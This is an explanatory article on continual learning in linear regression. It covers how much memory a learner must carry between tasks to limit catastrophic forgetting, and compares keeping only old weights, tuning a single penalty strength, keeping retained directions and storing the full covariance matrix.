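# Memory limits in continual learning: how much must be carried between tasks to avoid forgetting

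## The problem: learning tasks in sequence with a limited memory

In continual learning, a machine learning model trains on a sequence of tasks, one at a time, and has to do well on all of them at the end. Training on a new task moves the model's weights (its adjustable numbers, also called parameters) away from the values that suited the old tasks. Performance on the old tasks then drops, sometimes to about the level of a model that never trained on them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and the literature on it goes back to 1989.

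Retraining on all the old data would solve the problem, but a continual learner can't keep all of it. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual situation, in which memory limits leave room only for a subset of the old examples or some summary of them. The choice of what to keep determines a good part of how much the model forgets. *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* (Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory that could guide this choice as still in its infancy, and locates the central difficulty in the way the data distribution changes from task to task. Most of the exact results concern linear regression, the setting where researchers can calculate the trade-off between memory and error directly.

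### The two-task protocol

The simplest version of the problem has two tasks. The learner receives n labelled examples of task 1, fits a first set of weights, w₁, and then deletes the examples. What it keeps is the *carried state*, and the memory budget limits how many numbers that state can contain. The learner then receives n examples of task 2 and uses them and the carried state to fit a second set of weights, w₂, without seeing task 1's data again. The final score is the error of w₂ on task 1 plus its error on task 2.

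*Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2023) studies a low-memory form of this protocol, in which the learner keeps only w₁ after the deletion, or d numbers for a model with d weights. Other learners keep more. The benchmark for all of them is *joint training*, which fits one set of weights to both datasets at once. Zhao and colleagues call its result the oracle estimator because it requires simultaneous access to both datasets, which a continual learner lacks.

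### Linear regression, in two dimensions

Linear regression predicts a number y, called the label, as a weighted sum of d input numbers. With two inputs, the prediction is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second. The squared error is the square of the difference between the prediction and the label, and training adjusts the weights to make the average squared error small.

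How much error a wrong weight causes depends on the inputs. In two dimensions, task 1's inputs might form a cigar-shaped cloud of dots centred on the origin. The d × d covariance matrix G describes the cloud's shape, with the mean square of each input coordinate on the diagonal and the mean product of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. Its eigenvectors point along the cigar's long and short axes, which are at right angles. The eigenvalue for each axis is the mean square of the inputs along it (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2011, *Random design analysis of ridge regression*). Task 2 has its own cloud and covariance matrix, H.

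Now take a second sheet, on which each dot is a choice of the two weights. Let w* be the best choice. Hsu and colleagues show that any other w has an error above the minimum of

(w − w*)ᵀ G (w − w*) = g₁δ₁² + g₂δ₂² + … + g_dδ_d²,

where g_j is the j-th eigenvalue of G and δ_j is how far w lies from w* along the j-th eigenvector. The error surface is a bowl. It is steep in the directions where the inputs vary a lot and nearly flat where they hardly vary, so the long axis of the input cloud is the steep direction of the bowl. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01. A weight error of 0.5 along the first axis then costs 0.25, and the same error along the second costs 0.0025. This steepness is what *curvature* means here.

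Two such bowls are enough to produce forgetting. Suppose task 1's inputs spread out horizontally and task 2's vertically, so that the eigenvalues swap places. Task 2's examples then contain very little information about the first weight, and noise in their labels can move that weight a long way with almost no increase in task 2's loss. The same move greatly increases task 1's loss. Zhao and colleagues use this pair of tasks to construct their bad case for a learner whose penalty has the same strength in every direction.

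### Forgetting, intransigence and excess risk

Write R₁(w) and R₂(w) for the expected squared error of w on the two tasks. *Excess risk* is the total error of the final weights minus the lowest total that any weights could reach:

excess risk = R₁(w₂) + R₂(w₂) − min (R₁ + R₂).

*Forgetting* is the rise in task 1's error while the learner trains on task 2:

forgetting = R₁(w₂) − R₁(w₁).

*Intransigence* is the error that remains on each task just after the learner has trained on it:

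intransigence = [R₁(w₁) − min R₁] + [R₂(w₂) − min R₂].

When we add the last two quantities, forgetting and intransigence, R₁(w₁) cancels and the sum is R₁(w₂) + R₂(w₂) − min R₁ − min R₂. If a single weight vector minimises both errors, then min R₁ + min R₂ equals min (R₁ + R₂), and the sum equals the excess risk. If no single vector does, the sum exceeds the excess risk by min (R₁ + R₂) − min R₁ − min R₂, which is the extra error that even the best compromise between the tasks incurs. With T tasks, the same cancellation happens for every task before the last.

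As an invented example using the two bowls above, suppose w₁ misses w* by 0.1 in the first weight and 0.5 in the second. Its excess error on task 1 is 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0125. After task 2 the misses are 0.6 and 0.1, which gives an excess error of 0.3601 on task 1 and 0.0136 on task 2. Forgetting is 0.3476 and intransigence is 0.0261, and they add up to the excess risk, 0.3737. Almost all of the excess risk here is forgetting. A penalty that held the weights at w₁ would bring forgetting to zero, but the excess error on task 2 would then be 0.2501, almost all of it from the miss of 0.5 in the second weight. That error counts as intransigence, so minimizing forgetting alone is a poor target.

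The two terms entered the field as measurements on image classifiers. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) observed the same tension: heavy regularisation (a strong penalty for moving away from old weights) reduces forgetting and raises intransigence, and weak regularisation does the reverse. But their definitions differ from the ones above. They measure forgetting as the drop from the model's best past accuracy on the old task. If accuracy on task 1 is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four tasks, their forgetting score is 0.3, whereas a comparison with the accuracy just after task 1 gives 0.2. They measure intransigence as the accuracy gap between the model and a jointly trained reference model on the newest task alone. These scores don't sum to an excess risk, so they can't be used directly in the linear theory.

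### What the learner can carry, and what it costs

A common way to use the carried state is a quadratic penalty. In the form that Li, Wu and Braverman, in *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization*, analyse, the learner picks the w that minimises

(average squared error on task 2's examples) + (w − w₁)ᵀ M (w − w₁).

M is the *importance matrix*, which sets the penalty for moving the weights in each direction. The simplest choice is one number γ, the *penalty strength*, applied equally in all directions. A more detailed choice is to store k *retained directions* and penalise movement only along those. The most detailed is the whole covariance matrix G of task 1's training inputs.

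In linear regression, a learner can replace task 1's examples with a summary and lose nothing it needs for joint training. If w₁ is the least-squares fit to task 1 and G is the average of xxᵀ over the task's inputs x, then the average squared error of any w on task 1's examples is exactly a constant plus (w − w₁)ᵀ G (w − w₁). A learner that stores w₁ and G can therefore minimise the joint-training objective without the examples. With d weights, the linear problem never requires storing more than about d²/2 numbers, however many examples there were. A learner with less memory must choose what to keep, and Li, Wu and Braverman show that excess risk falls as the number of stored vectors grows.

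The table shows how many numbers are stored for a linear model with 200 weights, the size Zhao and colleagues simulate, and for a neural network with a million weights.

| What the learner keeps | Cost | d = 200 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | d | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| One penalty strength γ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal of an importance matrix | d | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 retained directions | kd | 2,000 | 10,000,000 |
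| 50 retained directions | kd | 10,000 | 50,000,000 |
| Full importance matrix | d(d + 1)/2 | 20,100 | about 500 billion |
| 100 labelled examples | m × (input size + 1) | 20,100 | 307,300 |

A full importance matrix is symmetric, so storing it takes about d²/2 numbers. Each retained direction also has a weight, but the learner can absorb it into the length of the vector. Every penalty also requires storing the old network weights, since it measures distance from them. *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (2023) therefore lists the memory for elastic weight consolidation, a widely used penalty method with a diagonal matrix, as twice the number of parameters. A *sketch*, a small random compression of the importance matrix, stores d numbers per row, so 50 rows take as much memory as 50 directions. Sketches with at most 50 rows beat the diagonal in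 the experiments Li, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) report in *Lifelong Learning with Sketched Structural Regularization*.

At four bytes per number, the full matrix would take up two terabytes, while the network's weights take up four megabytes. Chaudhry and colleagues reject the full matrix as infeasible for this reason and use only the diagonal instead.

In the last row, the memory an example takes depends on the size of the input, not the size of the model. In linear regression the two sizes are the same, so an example (201 numbers with its label) takes about as much memory as a direction (200), and 100 examples take exactly as much as the full matrix. The network column assumes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, as in the common test set CIFAR-100, with 3,072 numbers each. One retained direction in that network takes as much space as about 325 labelled images. Memory figures from a linear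 theorem therefore need to be recalculated before they are applied to a large model. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) counts the two kinds of memory separately, as rank times d for a low-rank penalty and buffer size times sample size for stored examples.

*Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (2025) reports that penalties based on old weights use few resources but often perform worse than stored examples, and that neither performs as well as training on all the data at once.

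*Forget Forgetting* (2025) argues that storage is often cheap and that GPU time is the larger expense, which is a fair objection to counting stored numbers at all. In its comparison on eight tasks, plain sequential training took about 138 minutes. Mixing in stored examples took about 315 minutes with the smallest store and 449 with the largest, while the average score varied between 0.33 and 0.40 with no steady gain from a bigger store. Computation may therefore be the limit that matters where disks are cheap and old data is legal to keep. Memory limits matter most where the learner must delete the data or the model runs on a small device.

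### The assumptions most of the theory shares

**One weight vector is optimal for both tasks.** *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) describes this assumption geometrically for data without noise. When a task has fewer examples than weights, many weight vectors fit it perfectly, and in two dimensions they form a line. The assumption is that the two tasks' lines cross, so a crossing point solves both. This rules out tasks that contradict each other. For example, if flats cost twice as much per square metre in one city as in another, and the inputs don't include the city, no single weight on floor area is right for both, and joint training would fail too. Zhao and colleagues expect a modest extra error term when the true weights differ a little, but say that continual learning may not work at all when they differ a lot. They leave the analysis to others. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional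 Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues, 2026) allows each task its own true weights.

**The two covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors.** The axes of the two input clouds must line up, though their proportions may be very different. The d-dimensional problem then splits into d separate one-dimensional ones, which shortens the formulas. The assumption excludes a second cloud tilted relative to the first, where a change that helps task 2 along one of its own axes disturbs several of task 1's directions at once. This looks like the least worrying of the assumptions, at least for a learner that can choose its whole importance matrix. Zhao and colleagues prove that, without it, some choice of penalty still keeps the estimation error from rising at any task. Their simulations, with 20 tasks of 150 examples each, violate the assumption because random sampling tilts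 the axes, but their method still converges to the oracle estimator.

**The label noise averages zero for every input.** Each label equals the true weighted sum plus an independent random error with variance σ². *An elementary analysis of ridge regression with random design* (2022) calls the zero-average condition standard, "although restrictive when the dimension d is low". The condition excludes a true relationship that curves, or an instrument that reads too high for large inputs. In those cases part of the error is systematic, and a linear model cannot average it away.

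No real neural network satisfies all of this, but the linear case is still worth studying because parts of it carry over. Zhao and colleagues note that for other convex losses, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss plays the role of the covariance. *The Ideal Continual Learner* also points to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model during training.

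### Fixed design and random design

In a *fixed design* analysis, the inputs are given and only the labels are random. The learner is tested on the same inputs with fresh labels, so, as Hsu and colleagues note, the analysis assesses accuracy only on inputs the learner has already seen. In a *random design* analysis, the inputs are also random, and the learner is tested on new ones.

Under fixed design, the excess risk of joint training is simple to calculate for two tasks with aligned axes. By the oracle formula of Zhao and colleagues, the expected squared error in the weights along direction j is σ²/(n(g_j + h_j)), where h_j is the eigenvalue of H. The two tests together weight this squared error by g_j + h_j, so the eigenvalues cancel and every direction contributes σ²/n. The total excess risk is therefore σ²d/n. With d = 200 weights, n = 1,000 examples per task and σ² = 1, this is 0.2,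 which is the target for a memory-limited learner.

With random design, the training sample can again misrepresent the task. Li, Wu and Braverman give an example in which each input has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. A position that comes up with probability 1/(10n) has about a 90 per cent chance of never appearing among n training examples, but errors there still count towards the test error. The learner then has no evidence about the corresponding weight, and the state it carries between tasks cannot supply any.

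For a single task, *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (2023) shows what changes when the inputs are random rather than fixed. The penalty acts as if it were somewhat stronger than its nominal value. The error from label noise also grows by a factor of 1/(1 − df/n), where n is the number of examples and df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of directions the penalised fit uses. If df is half of n, this error doubles; if df is nine tenths of n, it is ten times as large. Hsu and colleagues find that errors in the estimated covariance have only a second-order effect once the sample is large enough. Fixed-design results are therefore a decent guide when a learner has many more examples than active directions, but too optimistic when the two numbers are close.

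## Keeping only the old weights and setting one penalty strength

The cheapest useful carried state is the old weights alone. The learner starts task 2 at w₁ and trains until the loss stops falling. When several weight vectors fit task 2 equally well, gradient descent from w₁ ends at the one nearest to w₁. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, an earlier paper by Li, Wu and Braverman, writes this update as

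w₂ = w₁ + (X₂ᵀX₂)⁻¹ X₂ᵀ (y₂ − X₂w₁),

where the rows of X₂ are task 2's inputs and y₂ holds its labels. The last bracket is what w₁ gets wrong on task 2, and the rest of the formula turns that error into the smallest correction that removes as much of it as possible. The inverse here is a pseudo-inverse: it inverts the matrix along directions in which the inputs vary and returns zero along the others.

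The update therefore keeps the old weights only in directions where task 2's inputs do not vary at all. In every other direction, it replaces them with task 2's least-squares estimate, even if task 2's data provide little evidence about that direction. If task 2's inputs vary in all d directions, w₂ does not depend on w₁, so storing w₁ has no benefit.

### How much the learner forgets without a penalty

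With aligned axes and a shared w*, the calculation splits into one small problem per direction. Along direction j, label noise gives w₁ an expected squared error of σ²/(n g_j). Task 1's loss multiplies this by g_j, so the direction contributes σ²/n to the error on task 1. Training on task 2 then substitutes an estimate with an expected squared error of σ²/(n h_j). Task 1's loss still multiplies by g_j, so the contribution becomes (σ²/n)(g_j/h_j). The rise is (σ²/n)(g_j/h_j − 1), and adding it up over the directions that both tasks use gives the result that Li, Wu and Braverman prove:

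expected forgetting = (σ²/n)(tr(G H⁻¹) − rank(GH)).

The trace is the sum of the ratios g_j/h_j, and the rank counts the shared directions. A ratio is large when task 1 uses a direction heavily and task 2 barely samples it. For the two bowls in the previous section, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 in opposite order, the ratios are 100 and 0.01. At n = 1,000 and σ² = 1, forgetting is 98.01/1,000, or about 0.098. On the same problem, joint training has a total excess risk of 0.002.

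This learner's intransigence is small, at (σ²/n)(rank G + rank H). Its forgetting plus its intransigence, minus the excess risk of joint training, is exactly (σ²/n) tr(G H⁻¹). This is the total excess risk added by carrying only w₁. Even when the two tasks are identical, the trace is d, and the learner ends up with twice the excess risk of joint training because it overwrote everything it had learned from the first n examples.

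Li, Wu and Braverman use the trace as a test of task similarity. If joint training can solve the pair, the unpenalised learner can also solve it if and only if tr(G H⁻¹) is small compared with n. Their simplest example of failure has one direction with g = 1 and h = 1/n. Task 2 then holds about one example's worth of information on that weight, and forgetting stays near σ² at every sample size. They let h shrink as n grows to describe problems that are hard at any n. For a fixed pair of tasks, forgetting falls as 1/n, and the trace shows how many examples are needed to reach a given level. For the two bowls, reducing forgetting to 0.01 takes about 9,800 examples per task.

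The risk comes from directions that task 2 samples only weakly, because the learner then fully adopts a very noisy estimate. Directions that task 2 never samples do no harm, since the update doesn't change the weights along them.

The order of the tasks also matters. Suppose a broad task has eigenvalues 1 and 1, and a narrow task has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. If the broad task comes first, the trace is 101 and forgetting at n = 1,000 is 0.099. If the narrow task comes first, the trace is 1.01 and forgetting is slightly negative, which means the second task improves the weights for the first. When the order can be chosen, it helps to put the task with the better-spread inputs last.

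A learner that kept only w₁ can't compute tr(G H⁻¹), because it deleted G. If it also kept one number, the largest eigenvalue of G, it could multiply that by tr(H⁻¹) to get a usable upper bound on the trace. For the two bowls, the bound is 101 and the true value is 100.01.

The analysis so far assumes that one weight vector suits both tasks. Li, Wu and Braverman also analyze tasks with different best weights. If the best weights differ by Δ_j along a direction that both tasks use, forgetting gains a term g_jΔ_j², which does not shrink with more data. For example, a difference of 0.1 in a direction with g_j = 1 adds 0.01 to forgetting at any sample size.

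There is one setting in which old weights alone may be enough. Goldfarb and Hand (2025), in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*, study models with far more weights than examples. Task 2 is task 1 with its inputs randomly rotated, an idealised version of a common benchmark that shuffles the pixels of each image. The labels depend on s hidden features, and the learner sees d noisy mixtures of these. Goldfarb and Hand prove that, with high probability, forgetting as a fraction of what the learner first gained on task 1 is at most

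78√(n/d) / (1 − 72√(s/n) − 18n/d).

In a space with very many dimensions, the few directions in which task 2's examples move the weights are nearly at right angles to the few that matter for task 1. The trend is credible, but the constants are too large to help in choosing a model's size. Even with the denominator set to 1, a guarantee of 10 per cent requires about 600,000 weights per example.

### Adding a penalty

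The next cheapest learner stores one more number, γ, and adds γ‖w − w₁‖² to the average squared error on task 2's examples.

Along each direction, the new weight is a weighted average of task 2's own estimate, with coefficient h_j/(h_j + γ), and the old weight, with coefficient γ/(h_j + γ). When task 2 provides plenty of evidence about a direction, h_j is much larger than γ and the penalty hardly matters, but the old weight dominates when the evidence is weak.

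For a direction that task 1 uses, the risk theorem of Li, Wu and Braverman comes down to

forgetting = (σ²/n) · h_j(g_j − h_j − 2γ)/(h_j + γ)²

intransigence = (σ²/n) · [1 + h_j(h_j + γ²/g_j)/(h_j + γ)²].

For a direction that task 1 does not use (g_j = 0), there is nothing to forget. The first fit sets that weight to zero, though, and the penalty then pulls the learner towards this uninformed zero. The intransigence is

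(σ²/n) · h_j²/(h_j + γ)² + h_jγ²(w*_j)²/(h_j + γ)².

The last term is a bias, and it comes from the penalty, not from noise.

If γ equals g_j, the weighted average equals the one that joint training computes. So the ideal penalty in each direction is the curvature of task 1 in that direction, but this method uses a single γ for all d directions.

Li, Wu and Braverman's second example shows this compromise. It has two weights, with true values 0 and 1, if we leave out some extra directions in which both tasks have eigenvalue 1. Task 1 has eigenvalues 1 and 0, and task 2 has 1/n and n^(−2/3), which are 0.001 and 0.01 at n = 1,000. The ideal γ is 1 for the first weight, which needs protection, and 0 for the second, which is new to the learner. The table shows the formulas' results for several values of γ, with σ² = 1.

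| γ | Forgetting | Bias | Intransigence from noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.0030 | 1.002 |
| 0.001 | 0.249 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 | 0.251 |
| 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.0025 | 0.0013 | 0.0119 |
| 0.025 | 0.0014 | 0.0051 | 0.0011 | 0.0076 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0083 | 0.0010 | 0.0094 |
| 1 | 0.0000 | 0.0098 | 0.0010 | 0.0108 |

Li, Wu and Braverman set γ to n^(−2/3), which is 0.01 at n = 1,000. That cuts forgetting from about 1.0 to about 0.008 but adds a bias of 0.0025. They chose this value to prove that excess risk falls as n^(−2/3), and the best value at this n is higher, near 0.025. Even with the best γ, excess risk is nearly four times the 0.002 that joint training reaches.

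Here, setting γ too small does much more harm than setting it too large. A γ 25 times too small gives an excess risk of 0.251, while a γ 40 times too large gives 0.0108. This is because failing to learn a weight adds at most h_j(w*_j)² to the excess risk, which is 0.01 in this case. If the true second weight were 10 instead of 1, that maximum would be 1, and too strong a penalty would do about as much damage as no penalty.

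The same paper gives conditions under which some γ works, which also narrow the range to search. The penalty strength γ must be much larger than tr(G)/n, or it does not protect the faintly sampled directions. It must also be much smaller than n/tr(G⁻¹), or it ties the learner to noisy old weights. For true weights of ordinary size, it must also be much smaller than 1. In the example, these conditions put γ between 0.001 and 1.

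### When tuning succeeds and when it fails

Li, Wu and Braverman tested the theory on simulated problems with 200 weights and σ² = 1. Both tasks have the eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, but attached to different directions. In Q(5,0), task 2 has the first five eigenvalues in reverse order. Q(15,0) reverses the first fifteen, and Q(15,15) also reverses the next fifteen. The true weights are 1 in the leading directions and then decrease slowly. For each sample size, they averaged the excess risk over 20 runs and used the best possible γ for the penalised learner.

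On Q(5,0), excess risk fell towards zero at the same rate for joint training, the unpenalised learner and the penalised one. On Q(15,0) the unpenalised learner fell behind, but the penalised one still matched the rate of joint training. On Q(15,15) both continual learners were clearly slower than joint training.

The similarity test predicts the first two results. The trace is about 216 for Q(5,0) and about 22,000 for Q(15,0), so without a penalty, forgetting at n = 2,000 is about 0.008 and 10.9 respectively. For Q(15,15) the trace only doubles, to about 44,000, which does not explain why tuning stops working. The penalised formulas show why. At n = 2,000, keeping forgetting below 0.5 in the first direction requires γ above about 0.0002. But task 1 leaves some weights in the second block extremely noisy, and keeping the worst of them from adding more than 0.5 to the error on task 2 requires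 γ below about 0.00001. No single γ meets both conditions, so only penalties that differ by direction can solve the problem.

These simulations make the penalty look better than it would in practice, because they use the γ with the lowest true risk in each case, and a real learner can't observe the true risk.

### Many tasks

With T tasks, the learner penalises movement away from the most recent weights and still carries d numbers plus γ. The noise of every task now passes through the same weights. Karpel and colleagues calculate how this affects the best fixed γ. They assume random inputs with independent coordinates of equal variance, and at most as many examples as weights in each task. Each task's true weights are drawn independently around a common mean w*. They measure error as the squared distance from the learned weights to the true ones, averaged over the tasks.

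For inputs with variance 1 and a loss averaged over the n examples, their rule for long sequences becomes

γ ≈ 2T / ln[ 4nT‖w*‖² / (d(σ² + τ²(1 + n/d))) ],

where τ² is the average squared distance of a task's true weights from w*. The best strength therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of tasks, as T/ln T.

The logic is easiest to follow when all tasks share the same true weights, so that τ² = 0. For large γ and weights that start at zero, the exact formula of Karpel and colleagues reduces to roughly

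e^(−2T/γ)‖w*‖² + σ²d/(2nγ).

The first term is the part of w* that the learner has not learned after T small steps. The second is the label noise that recent tasks have left in the weights. Raising γ reduces this noise but slows learning. Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives the T/ln T rule.

In an invented case, each task has half as many training examples as the model has weights, with σ² = 1 and ‖w*‖² = 1. By the exact formula, the best γ is about 5.2 for 10 tasks and about 260 for 1,000 tasks. The error after 1,000 tasks is then 0.0043, compared with about 0.002 for joint training on all 1,000 datasets. Without any penalty, the error settles at 2, which is worse than the error of 1 from leaving every weight at zero. More tasks don't reduce it because the learner fits all the noise in each new one.

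Karpel and colleagues recommend tuning γ on a short sequence and then scaling it in proportion to T, for instance multiplying by 100 to go from 10 tasks to 1,000. They drop the logarithm because other unknown quantities inside it may matter more in practice. In the invented example, multiplying 5.2 by 100 gives 520 and an error of 0.024, more than five times the lowest error. Scaling by T/ln T instead multiplies γ by 33, which gives 173 and an error of 0.0057, so the logarithm is worth keeping unless a trial shows otherwise. In this example, a penalty that is too strong does more harm than one that is too weak, the reverse of the two-task example, because it keeps the learner from picking up w* itself.

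If the true weights differ between tasks, any fixed penalty strength γ eventually becomes too weak. Karpel and colleagues prove that, past some point, the average error then rises with every further task. A learner that doesn't know how long it will run can't set the best fixed strength in advance.

They also tested the rule on handwritten digits, with a linear model and with a small neural network that had 500 hidden units. The models had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 500 training images with a fifth of the labels flipped at random. The best γ grew roughly as T/ln T in both models. Its size did not match the formula, and Karpel and colleagues trace most of the mismatch to correlations between pixels. Every task used the same images, and only the labels changed. The test therefore supports the growth rate for noisy repetitions of similar tasks, but it has little bearing on the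 danger described earlier, where the second task barely samples a direction that the first relies on.

In *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime*, Karpel, Evron and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern in logistic regression with yes-or-no labels. With Gaussian inputs and one set of true weights, the best fixed strength again grows as T/log T. Excess risk then falls as log T/T, and no method can make it fall faster than 1/T. They also find that penalizing the absolute size of each change instead of its square helps in short sequences when most of the true weights are zero, but over long sequences the excess risk with this penalty cannot fall faster than 1/log²T.

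A learner can get the same effect without an explicit penalty by stopping early on each task. Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, show that the number of gradient steps per task times the step size plays the role of 1/γ. For a fixed number of steps, the best step size shrinks as ln T/T, and the error nearly matches that of the best penalty with much less computation. They also identify a pattern of task variation for which the best step size stays finite however long the sequence is. The T/ln T rule therefore depends on the true weights scattering independently around one mean.

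### Raising the penalty as tasks accumulate

Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, ask how fast the error can fall in the worst case. Their assumptions are nearly the opposite of those above. The labels have no noise, and one weight vector fits every task perfectly. The input covariances can be anything, and their axes need not align. The tasks arrive in random order from a fixed collection, and the paper bounds the training loss averaged over that whole collection.

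Before their work, the best bound that did not depend on the number of weights fell only as 1/T^(1/4), for learners without a penalty. No method can guarantee better than 1/T. Levinstein and colleagues narrow this gap with a fixed penalty and close it with an increasing one. Write r for the largest eigenvalue of any task's input covariance. If all tasks have n examples, their two choices are

- a fixed γ = r(ln T − 1), with a loss of at most 5 ln T/T times a constant;
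- a rising γ_t = (13r/3)(T + 1)/(T − t + 2) for the t-th task, with a loss of at most 20/(T + 1) times the same constant.

For 100 tasks, the fixed penalty is 3.6r. The rising one starts at 4.3r, reaches only 8.4r at the fiftieth task, and then climbs to 219r at the last. This leaves early tasks free to change the weights but allows very little change in late ones. The rising schedule improves the guarantee only modestly. Its bound is lower than the fixed penalty's only beyond about 50 tasks, and at 1,000 tasks it is lower by a factor of 1.7. Both choices require knowing T in advance.

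Karpel and colleagues find that the best γ goes to zero when there is no noise and all tasks share the same true weights. This appears to conflict with the result of Levinstein and colleagues, but the two cover different cases. Karpel and colleagues describe average behaviour when every task samples all directions evenly. Levinstein and colleagues guard against the worst collection of tasks, in which fitting one task perfectly can undo part of another even without noise.

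Levinstein and colleagues left open whether the fast rate needs a penalty, and newer work suggests that it does not. Two recent papers prove convergence rates for stochastic gradient descent, which takes one step at a time on a randomly chosen loss. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) notes that such results carry over to continual linear regression when the learner trains on each task to convergence. Its successor, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026), proves a rate of 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, for every constant step size below 2/β, where β is the largest curvature. In the translation that Levinstein and colleagues use, unpenalised training corresponds to a step size of 1/β, well inside that range. So for noiseless tasks that one weight vector can solve, a penalty probably improves the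 rate by no more than logarithmic factors. There is a stronger case for a penalty when labels are noisy or when no single weight vector solves every task.

### Tuning γ

A learner partway through a sequence has only the current data and the previous weights. Zhao, Su and Yang (2025), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Generalization Performance in Continual Ridge Regression*, warn that standard cross-validation may fail for this reason. Cross-validation picks the γ with the lowest error on held-out examples, which here all come from the newest task. In the two-weight example above, minimising the error on task 2 alone would select a γ of about 0.0018. The excess risk would be 0.13, seventeen times the lowest achievable, and almost all of it would be forgetting, because task 2's examples contain little information about the direction that needs protection.

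Zhao, Su and Yang suggest choosing γ afresh at each task to minimise the average risk over the tasks so far. They acknowledge that this greedy choice may not be best for the end of the sequence. Their simulations used the true risk to choose γ, so the approach serves more as a benchmark than as a practical method. They simulated 20 tasks of 100 examples each, using models with 60, 120 or 240 weights. Dividing the chosen γ by 20 raised the average risk and delayed the point at which earlier tasks began to help with new ones. In one series, where the scale of the inputs grew from task to task, the average risk rose to a peak before it fell, even with the original γ, so a rising average risk is not enough to show that γ is wrong.

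Tuning γ requires some measurement of the old tasks, which uses memory. A linear learner with 200 weights and room for 100 old examples should store G instead, which leaves no γ to tune. In the network with a million weights, 100 small images take up little memory compared with the old weights, so there is room for a small test set. γ can also be tuned on a pilot sequence whose data the learner is allowed to keep, after which the learner carries only the resulting γ.

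A workable procedure is as follows.

1. Before deleting task 1's data, set aside some labelled examples that played no part in training, and record the error of w₁ on them. Store tr(G) too, which costs one number.
2. Hold out part of task 2's data. Train on the rest with γ = 0 and with a series of values about a factor of three apart, starting near tr(G)/n.
3. For each γ, measure the rise in error on the old examples and the error on task 2's held-out examples. Keep the γ with the smallest sum.
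4. If γ is too small, the old-task error rises during training on task 2, while the new-task error may look excellent. If γ is too large, the old-task error barely moves and the new-task error stays high, even on the examples the learner trained on.
5. For a long sequence, tune on about ten tasks and scale γ by T/ln T. Check the two errors again whenever the inputs change character, since the scaling rule assumes that they don't.

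If every γ in the series leaves one of the two errors high, tuning γ more finely won't help, and the learner has to carry some information about which directions matter.

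## Choosing how many directions to keep

Some pairs of tasks defeat every choice of γ but become easy once the learner stores a single direction. The third example in *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* shows this with two weights and the covariance matrices

G = diag(1, n⁻²), H = diag(n⁻¹, n⁻¹).

Suppose n = 1,000 and σ² = 1. Task 1 gives an expected squared error of 0.001 for the first weight but 1,000 for the second, because it provides almost no evidence about the second. Task 2 alone gives an error of 1 for each weight. The learner should therefore keep its old first weight and replace its old second weight.

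A single γ can't do both. Task 2's curvature is 0.001 in both directions, so each new weight is the same mixture, with a share a = γ/(0.001 + γ) from the old weight and 1 − a from task 2's estimate. Multiplying the squared errors by g + h gives the two contributions to the excess risk:

- first weight: 1.001 × [(1 − a)² + 0.001a²]
- second weight: 0.001001 × [(1 − a)² + 1,000a²]

They add up to 1.002 × [(1 − a)² + a²], which is smallest at a = ½, where γ = 0.001 and the excess risk is 0.501. More data doesn't help, because the minimum excess risk stays just above σ²/2 for every n.

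Suppose the learner penalises movement along the first direction only, with weight 1. The new first weight is then 99.9 per cent old weight and contributes 0.001. The second weight comes entirely from task 2 and also contributes 0.001, so the total is 0.002, the same as with joint training. *Fixed Design Analysis* conjectured that curvature information would solve such cases in general.

The calculation extends to any number of directions with aligned axes. Give direction j its own penalty γ_j, and add the formulas for forgetting and intransigence from the previous section. For a direction that both tasks use, the sum simplifies to

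excess risk = (σ²/n) · [1 + (h_j/g_j) · ((g_j − γ_j)/(h_j + γ_j))²].

Joint training has an error of σ²/n. Setting γ_j = g_j removes the second term, and setting γ_j = 0 turns it into g_j/h_j. Leaving direction j out of the penalty therefore adds (σ²/n)(g_j/h_j) to the error, and with room for only k directions, we have to choose which of these increases to accept.

### Storing the whole covariance matrix

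Storing w₁ and the full matrix G reproduces joint training on two tasks, as the first section explained. The same works for any number of tasks if the learner keeps a running sum A of the covariance matrices. At task t it does two things:

1. It minimises (average squared error on task t) + (w − w_{t−1})ᵀ A_{t−1} (w − w_{t−1}), which gives w_t.
2. It adds task t's covariance matrix to the sum, which gives A_t.

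After the first task, the penalty equals task 1's average squared error minus a constant. If the penalty equals the summed error of all earlier tasks minus a constant, then step 1 minimises the summed error of all tasks so far, which is the joint-training objective. This objective is quadratic, with its minimum at w_t and its curvature given by A_t, so the next penalty also equals the summed error so far minus a constant. With 200 weights, the learner stores 20,300 numbers however many tasks it has seen. The argument requires only a linear model and squared error, so it holds even if the tasks have different best weights, their axes are not aligned, or the noise is not well behaved.

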